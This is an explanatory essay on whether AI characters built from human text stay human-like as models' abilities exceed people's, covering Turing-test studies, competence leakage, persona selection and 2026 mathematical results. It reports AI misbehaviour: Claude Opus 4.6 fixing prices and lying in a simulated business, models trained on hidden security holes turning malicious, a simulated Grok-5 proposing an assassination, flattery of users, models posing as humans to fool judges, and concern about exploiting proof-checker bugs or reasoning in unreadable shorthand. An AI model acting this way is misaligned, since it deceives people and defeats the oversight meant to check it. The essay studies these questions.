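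In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the answer comes back as 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. According to IEEE Spectrum, a mathematician of his ability is unlikely to have left this error in by accident. The error supports that reading, because a person would get this answer by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds. Turing noted that a faulty machine might make an unsuitable sort of mistake, but a dropped carry is well suited to a machine imitating a person.

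A machine can pass as a man, but Turing wrote that a man who pretended to be the machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

### A nineteen-year-old with little general knowledge

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers play this game. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

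All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 were also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang, spoke only English and mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time. These instructions included the line, "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to."

| System | Judges chose it as the human, with the role | Without the role |
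|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | not tested | 23% |

A score of 50% would mean that judges could not tell the system from a person. When GPT-4.5 was given a description of a particular person to play, judges thought it was the human more often than they chose the real people it competed against. It usually lost when it was only told to seem human.

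Judges most often cited the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%) as the reason for their choice. Their choices tended to be more accurate when they mentioned how a witness handled questions or what a witness did not know. One judge picked the human because that witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Broad knowledge could therefore reveal that a witness is a model, much as Turing expected accurate arithmetic would.

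The researchers also had to slow the models down. Their software delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character, a typing speed of roughly 40 words a minute, and added time for reading and thinking.

It is hard to say how much of GPT-4.5's improvement came from feigned ignorance, because the role changed its style and message length too. The model also had few chances to reveal its knowledge, since the character wrote very short messages, the median game had only eight messages, and judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games.

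### Children who know too much

Roles are less convincing when the character has to answer test questions. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 short conversations. In one task, a parent explains that Maxi put his chocolate in a cupboard and went out to play, and that his mother then moved it to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi does not know about the move. Real three-year-olds often get this wrong, but most children get it right by four and a half.

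Overall, the models answered better and used more complex language when they played older children. But even as a one-year-old, GPT-4 usually got the Maxi question right, which requires understanding that another person holds a false belief. In one conversation, a simulated one-year-old who could barely say "cupboard" still gave the correct answer, "Cup-cup! Choco!"

It was also difficult to produce the mistakes a character would typically make. In another conversation, a model playing a two-year-old added a note that children of that age do not yet understand what others believe, so the child would name the place where the chocolate was last left. The chocolate was in the drawer, but the model named the cupboard, which was the right answer rather than the typical mistake its reasoning was meant to produce.

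More recent models still have this problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared real fifth-graders with six models instructed to answer as Norwegian fifth-graders. The table includes three of the models.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 37.8% |
| Real fifth-graders | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini in the role | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 in the role | 97.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash in the role | 98.5% |

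The real students missed about 31% of the questions, while Gemini-3.7-Flash missed one or two percent. Random guessing came closer to the students' overall pattern of results than any of the six models did.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), a study of simulated pupils in conversations with teachers, uses the term "competence leakage" for replies that show knowledge the pupil should not have. Such a reply is a failure even if it is factually correct. The study points out that developers train models to be helpful and accurate. That is probably part of the cause, but *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models also struggle to "unknow" things. Base models do reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do.

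A model playing a character may make mistakes that the character would not. According to *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a model playing a student tends either to solve problems the student could not or to fail at steps the student could manage. Simulated students then hardly differ from one another, because the model's own ability determines how well they all perform.

The researchers got better results when their system predicted in the third person what the student would do, instead of playing the student. On three sets of exam questions, the spread of predicted scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real spread than with the best role-playing method. This suggests that a predictor can contain a good deal of information about what a student doesn't know and still not use it when it plays the student. But the comparison was between whole systems, so other differences may have contributed.

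One possible explanation is that the Assistant is playing the child in the chat. Lu and colleagues found that a model playing a lawyer usually still described itself as a language model, and a simulated fifth-grader may likewise be the Assistant's impression of a fifth-grader. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* proposes adding a second model to estimate how likely such a person would be to know each fact. If 30% of ten-year-olds know something, the second model would let the character use it three times in ten, so the limit would come from outside the character.

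For the human-level claim, leakage matters most in adult roles. If a simulated ten-year-old knows too much, a simulated housing lawyer probably does too, and might know the boiling point of acetone, for example. Such a character could lack a human counterpart even though the prompt described an ordinary person.

### People from the past

A model that plays a Victorian engineer was trained on text about transistors. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares models in such roles to a time traveller who knows too much. *CHARM* (2026) tests role-playing models by asking historical characters whether they recognise modern concepts. An engineer who denies having heard of transistors may still be closer to the Alice who lied about the Olympics than to Bob, who knew nothing about them.

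It is easier to make a model imitate the style of a past period than to keep later knowledge out of its answers. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), researchers spent $29.50 to fine-tune a commercial model on about 200 passages from the period, and the results resembled the originals in style. But knowledge from pretraining can still leak into a fine-tuned model's answers. The surest remedy is to pretrain a model only on text from the period, which the researchers estimated would have cost $1,440 on commercial computers.

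*TimeCapsule* uses this approach with small models of 1.2 billion parameters. If the training text really contains nothing modern, no prompt can make the engineer explain a transistor from memory. The limit then applies to the predictor, and so to every character it can voice, even a very learned one. It is an open question whether such models can reason as well as those trained on the modern web.

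### A genius who does not exist

A role might also raise a character's ability. In March 2023, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could at best match human performance. Sutskever disagreed with that limit and suggested asking a capable enough network what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but the network could probably work out from data about ordinary people how such a person would behave.

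Sutskever reasoned that predicting people's words well requires understanding what produced them, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. A model that has learned how people's characteristics affect what they do could apply that knowledge to a set of characteristics that nobody has. He thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

This argument covers two cases, which affect the human-level claim differently. The imaginary person might combine strengths that different people already have, such as one scientist's patience and another's memory. This person would have no human counterpart, but someone could still match each strength. Or the person might have "far greater mental ability than the rest of us", as Sutskever put it. The character would then exceed human level in individual abilities, and the model would have to extend a pattern beyond all of its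 examples.

To play like a chess player rated 3000, a model has to find winning moves on the board as well as know how often such a player misses them. The rate is sometimes easy to extrapolate. Suppose players rated 1000 miss a certain kind of winning move 40% of the time, those rated 1500 miss it 20%, and those rated 2000 miss it 10%. The rate halves with every 500 points, so a player rated 3000 should miss the move about 2.5% of the time.

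The same applies to a great scientist. The model may correctly predict that such a person would solve a problem, yet be unable to write down the solution. Sutskever's proposal therefore depends on the model already being able to find the answer, or to work it out once the role prompts it to try, and he did say that it would have to be "smart enough". The role can then bring out ability that a more ordinary character would leave unused, but it cannot make up for ability the model lacks.

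When Sutskever spoke to Patel again in November 2025, his main point was that the models of the time generalised dramatically worse than people, according to *Ilya Sutskever*, a summary of the interview. His example was a model that fixes one bug in a program by introducing another, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so this is better evidence of his view then than of what is possible now.

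### Detectives and their authors

Much of the text about extraordinary minds in a model's training data is fiction. When Sherlock Holmes first meets Dr Watson, he sees at once that Watson has been in Afghanistan. He later explains that Watson looked like an army doctor, had a tan that stopped at the wrists and held one arm stiffly. Arthur Conan Doyle, who was a doctor and not a detective, didn't have to deduce any of this, because he could decide where Watson had been and then choose clues to fit. In a real doctor, the same tan and stiff arm could have another explanation, such as a fall from a horse in India.

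An author can also spend a week on a remark that the character makes in a second. An ordinary writer who also controls the facts can therefore create a character who seems much cleverer than the writer.

A predictor that learns from detective stories gets a lower penalty for predicting a bold conclusion from a few clues. Predicting the answers in Yudkowsky's list of prime factors took real mathematics because those answers were true, but in a detective story the predictor only has to find an answer the author might have chosen. So if a user asks for a genius, the model may imitate how authors portray genius, including the confidence and the lack of checking.

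Even a request for serious work can lead a model to write fiction. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a document titled "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a real solution to the problem of making AI safe or just as easily an April Fools' post. They suggest adding evidence that the document is real, such as a reliable source or detailed reviews by other researchers.

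Real geniuses have left writing too, and their answers had to be right. A model could learn a lot from this writing, although it is a tiny part of all text.

To tell whether a base model is extrapolating or imitating fictional genius, researchers could give it difficult problems whose answers became known only after its training. They would change only the description of the person answering and keep the amount of reasoning the same. The scores in this table are invented to illustrate what each explanation predicts.

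| What the model does | Competent professional | Best living expert | Person far abler than anyone alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolates to greater ability | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| Picks the best real person it can simulate | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Imitates fictional geniuses | 20% | 40% | 30%, with more confidence |

A base model is important here because post-training rewards correct answers directly. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that models can go beyond their training text. But those models had extensive post-training, so the discoveries are little help in deciding whether imagining a better mathematician would have been enough.

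Chess would allow a cleaner test of extrapolation alone. Zhang and colleagues trained models on games by weak players without including the players' ratings. Researchers could include the ratings, train only on games by players rated up to 1500, and then prompt the model for a game by a player rated 2000. They would compare it with one prompted at 1500, using the same temperature for both so that a majority vote could not explain any difference. Stronger play at 2000 would be good evidence for Sutskever's idea.

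The fifth-grade results give some reason to doubt that asking a model to be more able has much effect. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 98.5% in the role, so asking it to be less able could have lowered its score by at most 1.5 percentage points. But post-training rewards correct answers, so it would work against a request to be less able and not against a request to be more able.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

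Users do not fully control which character they get, because a predictor also infers the author from the text itself. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players were most likely outstanding humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer.

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of text. Suppose AIs write 1% of all documents and half of their documents reach a certain quality. If a share *h* of human documents also reaches it, the chance that an AI wrote a document of that quality is

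0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × *h*)

| Human documents that reach this quality | Chance that the author is an AI |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% |

These shares are invented too, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The better the text, the less likely a human wrote it, if AIs can reach that quality more often than people. The balance also shifts as AIs write more. If they wrote half of all documents, the chance in the first row would already be 83%.

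Hubinger and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in GPT-3.5. They gave it the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland essay that ended by naming "an AI writer" as its author. When they put "This article was written by" directly under the heading, with no essay in between, the model named someone called Sophia. It may have named an AI in the first case because the essay read like typical AI writing. The researchers also considered other explanations, including that post-training had taught the model to call itself an AI.

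This is why they warn that a request for superhuman work may produce a simulated AI. A request for Sutskever's imaginary genius would have the same result whenever the predictor rated an AI author as more likely than such a person. Describing the genius as hypothetical may avoid this, since the prediction then depends less on who could really have written the answer.

Hubinger and colleagues think the simulated AI could be dangerous even if it is less capable than the role implies. They compare it to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. The researcher is no cleverer than other people, but following the researcher's advice would still be unwise.

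They therefore recommend asking for no more than the model can do. A developer could write a series of prompts that imply better and better authors, measure the quality of the answers, and stop when it no longer improves. Each prompt beyond that point only makes an AI author more likely.

A good predictor playing a 19-year-old with little general knowledge should avoid giving perfect answers in twelve subjects, because they would be evidence that the speaker is someone else. Unlike a human character, the Assistant is openly an AI, and people expect such answers from an AI assistant, so the predictor doesn't need to limit its answers to stay in character.

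### What a base model expected of Claude-5

A predictor can base its portrayal of a more advanced AI only on what it has learned about AIs. For chess, that may include thousands of games by programs that are better than any person. In most other fields, descriptions of brilliant machines have traditionally come from science fiction, whose authors control the facts as Conan Doyle did in the Sherlock Holmes stories.

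A small experiment with DeepSeek v3.1, a Chinese base model, illustrates the result. The experimenter gave it a single line introducing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, none of which it could have seen in use. The model continued the line 50 times for each name at temperature 1. Two Claude models summarised the 150 continuations and selected some for the experimenter to read.

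Many of the continuations were incoherent. In the rest, the imagined assistants often did what existing ones do, such as explaining how a pendulum works or helping with code. Some flattered users who had vague scientific theories. Other continuations were closer to fiction. One introduced GPT-5 as "the most powerful AI to ever exist" and had it discuss what kind of body it would like. In another, Grok-5 proposed sending assassins to kill a head of state as part of a plan to extend humanity's reach into space.

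The characters with grander descriptions were not obviously more capable. One version of Grok-5 estimated that 8 billion people with 200 close relationships each would have 40 billion relationships in total. The correct figure is 800 billion, since each relationship involves two people. This error was probably not a deliberate attempt to seem human, unlike the wrong sum in Turing's dialogue.

The experiment did not measure ability, and a temperature of 1 makes careless errors more likely. A better test would give the same base model a set of problems with known answers and change only the assistant's name, from GPT-3 to GPT-5 and then to a version that does not exist yet. If the scores kept rising with the version number, the name would be affecting how able a character the model plays.

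## Whether the character stays human-like when its abilities do not

The Assistant first seemed puzzling because each of its abilities was within some person's reach, but no one person had them all. Even this weak sense of "human-level" stopped applying in mathematics in the autumn of 2026, when language models solved problems that nobody had solved before. But a character also has motives and a temperament, and these could stay human-like even when its abilities do not.

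### Problems that no person had solved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

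*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of these results, covers fields from logic to quantum computing. One result is that five colours are not enough to colour every point of a plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Another is a way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices in roughly *n*^2.25 steps, down from about *n*^2.37. The survey of AI and discovery with data up to August had found no clear change in that limit.

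The model did this with very little human help, but the number of results is weak evidence that it surpassed every mathematician on any one problem. Specialists might have solved some of these problems if they had spent long enough on them, as Thomas Bloom argued about the unit distance conjecture. A model that can attempt thousands of problems will find many of this kind.

It is harder to say the same of problems that many people had already tried. One concerns how many edges a path between two corners of a polyhedron may need. On a cube, the answer is three. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that this number never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of flat sides, however many dimensions the shape has.

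On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI proof that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest shape the proof constructs has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody could have found it by trying examples. The result also means that the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, cannot always be fast if it only moves from corner to corner.

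In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading a 2010 project in which mathematicians worked together on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A second group project, in 2015 and 2016, worked on a conjecture by Paul Erdős and Richard Rado about families of sets. OpenAI released a proof of the Erdős–Rado conjecture on the same day that the Hirsch conjecture was disproved. Hubinger and colleagues had extended the human limit to include what groups can do, and here a model settled two conjectures that organised groups had not, although nobody knows what the groups could have done with more time.

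### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is a claim about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. For a trillion, the true count is 37,607,912,018 and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never exceeds a fixed multiple of √*x* × log *x*.

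In August 2026, a research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros that provably satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's main library of mathematics, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

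Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on dividing the work with Claude. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards the matching setting for the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge gives one example. Mathematicians had long ago proved a related statement using the multiplicity of zeros, meaning how many times each zero counts. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of a construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested making the chain √*X* links long, where *X* is the number up to which the argument examines the primes. For primes up to a trillion, that would be a million links. Alpöge thought this line would make other mathematicians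 fall out of their chairs.

Since Alpöge guided the work for months, the proof shows what a mathematician and Claude can do together. The October results, most of which came from one prompt each, are better evidence of what a model can do alone. Breadth of knowledge may have mattered as much as depth. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people have all of that ready to use. If breadth did matter that much, the Assistant's lack of a human counterpart helped it exceed every person at a single task, much as the river lawsuit would have allowed.

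One person, Alessandro Masullo, may still match the result. He has written a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, but he says it is far from ready, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours of its release.

### Why automatic checks have no human limit

When a model is trained on problems with checkable answers, it learns from its own attempts instead of learning to predict a person's. A program marks the attempts, and an algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose mathematicians find a certain kind of proof in one attempt out of a hundred. A perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 would succeed at the same rate, but rewards can keep raising the rate towards 100% because they don't depend on how often people succeed. The method can work without any human text. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started with random parameters and reached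 superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without using human games. The method needs an occasional success to reward, and a model trained on human mathematics is much more likely to produce one. Otherwise, performance is limited by the marking program, the network and the available computing power, not by any writer's ability.

People disagree about how far this extends. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything developers can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a program can check a proof but not a wedding plan. METR staff had the same difficulty when they judged models' designs for new tests.

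### Can a character explain a very capable system?

People can become much better at something without changing much in other ways. A nervous medical student may become an excellent surgeon and still be nervous. Likewise, if post-training makes the predictor more capable, the Assistant could become more capable too, for example at mathematics, and keep its manner and values.

Researchers have argued online about whether the character would stay human-like if its abilities exceeded those of humans. One argued that characters stay close to the text the model learned from and so cannot be very capable. On this view, a system able to take over the world would owe its abilities to reward-based training, and a character learned from human text would do little to explain its behaviour. The researcher saw little uncertainty in this and offered to bet on it.

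Another took the argument seriously but replied that assistants already know things that nobody in the pretraining text knew. To run a web search, for example, a model has to write a request in an exact format that the surrounding software can read. Developers teach this format, called tool-calling syntax, in post-training. The model seems to infer an Assistant who knows the format but is otherwise much like a person.

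The example is sound but limited, because an engineer designed the format and a programmer could learn it in an afternoon. It shows that a character can have knowledge with no precedent in the text, but not that it can keep a human temperament while doing mathematics that no human has done. Alpöge's note would be a better example if it said more about Claude's character. He writes that the two of them had a great time together, which is how people describe working with a colleague, but one collaborator's warm account doesn't test whether Claude's temperament stayed human-like.

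Both sides also cited the observation that users once had to word a request very carefully to get a good answer and now mostly don't. The first person took this as a sign that models had moved away from their pretraining text. A third participant thought models now respond to requests more as people do, because rewards had strengthened the character at the expense of everything else the predictor could produce. The persona selection model fits this second explanation, since a model with one settled character needs the wording only to infer what the user wants, not to infer who will answer, as a base model does. The observation therefore does little to decide between the two sides.

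Some slips by assistants are better evidence. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why people crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver a product in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while it played a Pokémon game, and its decisions got worse when it wrote that way. Marks and colleagues think it unlikely that post-training rewarded such behaviour, so it probably comes from the human characters in the pretraining text. But none of these models could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the slips don't show whether the human traits would survive in a model that could.

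Marks and colleagues also say that the persona selection model did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it predates the mathematical results. They expect the model to come under more strain if developers train AIs for work unlike anything people do, such as reading genomic data directly or running hundreds of factories at once. A person's reactions are a poor guide to what anyone doing such work would want.

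One experiment suggests that the character may already not explain all of the model's behaviour. In it, a user's message promised the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 versions of the test, the model usually favoured the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task, while the base model typically stayed near 50%.

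The words belonged to the user, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected the coin flip if the model were simply predicting each speaker faithfully. Those preferences did predict the result, which supports the idea that the character matters. But either post-training spread the Assistant's preferences to other speakers, or it produced a preference that does not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues do not think the experiment settles which.

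### Who would prove the Riemann hypothesis?

If training on a reply makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, it is unclear what character a superhuman reply would produce. Nobody in the pretraining text has answered a request with a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. The model could infer that the Assistant is a friendly colleague with extraordinary talent, but the pretraining text also describes AIs that attempted the problem. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that was asked to prove the hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing material to do it.

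Rewarding a model for superhuman proofs might therefore make the Assistant more like the machines in such stories. This idea extends the persona selection model. But the training also includes what the Assistant says before and after each proof. Difficult proofs in ordinary, helpful conversations are evidence of an able and helpful assistant, and text from late 2026 includes many accounts of AIs that proved theorems without causing a catastrophe.

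Researchers could test whether the character stays human-like by training two copies of a model to the same level on checkable mathematics. In one copy, the Assistant would explain its work to a user, and in the other it would output only the proof. If the second copy then behaved more like a fictional superintelligence when users discussed other subjects, the character would depend on how the model had acquired its ability. If neither copy's character changed, mathematical ability would be similar to tool-calling syntax, which a model can learn without changing the rest of the character.

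The Assistant's beliefs about AI can also lag behind what AI can do. Mowshowitz describes a Claude model that gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Most human forecasters were surprised too, so the mistake was fairly human. But a person who had just helped prove the hypothesis would remember it, while a model whose training ended earlier has to rely on what people wrote about weaker systems.

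### Traits that have few precedents

Some of what developers want from the Assistant is rare in people and in fiction. Marks and colleagues list four such traits:

- real uncertainty about its own nature
- comfort with being switched off or modified
- the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself
- comfort with having no lasting memory.

A model that relies on human text to fill in how an assistant reacts to situations no human faces could easily get it wrong. Most people who learned that a company would switch them off tonight and change their personality tomorrow would be afraid or angry. HAL 9000, the best-known fictional computer facing shutdown, kills members of its crew to avoid being disconnected. There is hardly any precedent for working with copies of oneself. Because copies share the same gaps in their knowledge, one copy's agreement with another is weak evidence that either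 is right. A character modelled on a good human colleague might trust that agreement too much.

Training the Assistant only to state the desired attitude could go wrong. If developers train it to deny having confidential instructions from a company when it does have them, Marks and colleagues expect it to become more willing to lie in general. Training it to say that it cannot share the instructions keeps them confidential without that effect. A model trained to deny all emotion might infer that the Assistant has emotions and hides them. If developers trained the Assistant to say that it doesn't mind being switched off, the model could likewise infer that the Assistant does mind and is afraid to say so.

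Marks and colleagues therefore advise developers to write or generate stories and descriptions of AIs that have the unusual traits and behave admirably. Developers would mix these into the pretraining text or train on them in a separate stage before post-training. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, descriptions of well-behaved AIs improved the finished assistant. This supports the advice for good conduct in general, but gives weaker support for a trait such as ease with being modified, which a model cannot learn as readily from the many decent people in its training text.

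Anthropic has tried something similar with Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution treats Claude as a new kind of entity and mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain conduct, though it sets firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because its training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new model of what an AI assistant can be.

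The argument for accepting oversight does not depend on the overseers being cleverer. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may still have flawed values, and its proofs would look the same either way. The argument therefore suits a very capable character better than an argument based on human expertise would. However, a model that learns the argument may not act on it.

### How far character training spreads

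In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' behaviour on the test but not in separate audits.

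It is surprising that the advice worked so well, since people who give good advice don't always follow it. But in December 2026, Jack Lindsey, one of the three researchers behind the persona selection model, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

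By contrast, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to hide security holes in code made it malicious in unrelated conversations. A single settled character should change as a whole in both cases. The results may differ because some replies are much stronger evidence of character than others. The table treats training as updating the odds between a well-meaning character and a malicious one, starting with a 95% probability of the well-meaning one. The last column is calculated from the other figures, which are invented.

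| Reply in training | A well-meaning character would give it | A malicious character would give it | Chance that the character is well-meaning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a hidden security hole | 0.1% | 10% | 16% |
| Ordinary helpful answer | 99.9% | 90% | 95.5% |
| Careful advice on a hard dilemma | 60% | 5% | 99.6% |

One hidden security hole almost reverses the odds that the character is good rather than malicious. An ordinary good answer hardly changes them, because a malicious character would usually give it too. Advice on a hard dilemma is more informative, which may be why it worked for Kutasov and colleagues. Good conduct in cases very like a test could also come from a third character, one who behaves well in that kind of test but not necessarily elsewhere. Examples from a single setting would not distinguish this character from a thoroughly good one.

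Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat training as only such updating, and Lindsey's observation supports their view. If character training often affects only the contexts it covers, the Assistant is less unified than a person, and a developer who sees it behave well in one setting learns less about how it will behave in others. This problem grows as systems become more capable, because they can act in settings that nobody thought to include in training.

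### Power, motives and checking

Supporters of the human limit hoped that it would give AI systems limited power, familiar motives and checkable output. The hope for limited power has fared worst. It depended on imitation, and developers no longer rely on imitation where a program can check the answers. Fields without such checks may still have something like a human limit for now, but mathematics and programming do have them, and those are the skills that AI research uses most. People had little warning. A week before Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one around 2035.

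The case for familiar motives is stronger. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits people already understand, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Because models seem to reuse the internal patterns they learned from human characters, researchers could also look for those traits inside the network. But familiar motives can still lead to harm. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to increase its profits, a motive any competition lawyer would recognise. Courts can usually deal with human price-fixers because other people can follow their methods, but investigators might not even detect a scheme by a character far better at mathematics than any of them.

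People originally hoped to check a model's output by reading its reasoning as a series of short steps in ordinary English. The Riemann proof, by contrast, is 17 million lines of code that nobody has read in full. If a line averages ten words, reading them all at an average speed would take about six years of full-time work. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that the code is a proof at all, because a proof should give people understanding.

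Some AI proofs are easier to follow. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. For now, a person can know that the full hypothesis is true without being able to explain why. People may eventually unpack the full proof too, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly.

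That knowledge is secure because people had to check only a small part of the work themselves. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof. These programs ran on a copy with no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original could interfere. Huiberts likewise accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without reading it, because it came with a Lean certificate.

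In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how AI models became very good during 2026 at finding bugs in the programs that check Lean proofs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one try without being told to. He built a checker with a proof of its own correctness, and it was among those that accepted Alpöge's code.

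This protection only works when people can state precisely what they want. Experts could vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because it takes only a few lines, but nobody has written a comparable statement of what makes a research plan good or an AI system safe. Even in mathematics, only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about Lean. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error. Outside mathematics, people often have to rely on reading the model's reasoning, and future models might reason in a shorthand that people can't read. Marks and colleagues expect the reasoning to stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but they don't know whether the model treats it that way.
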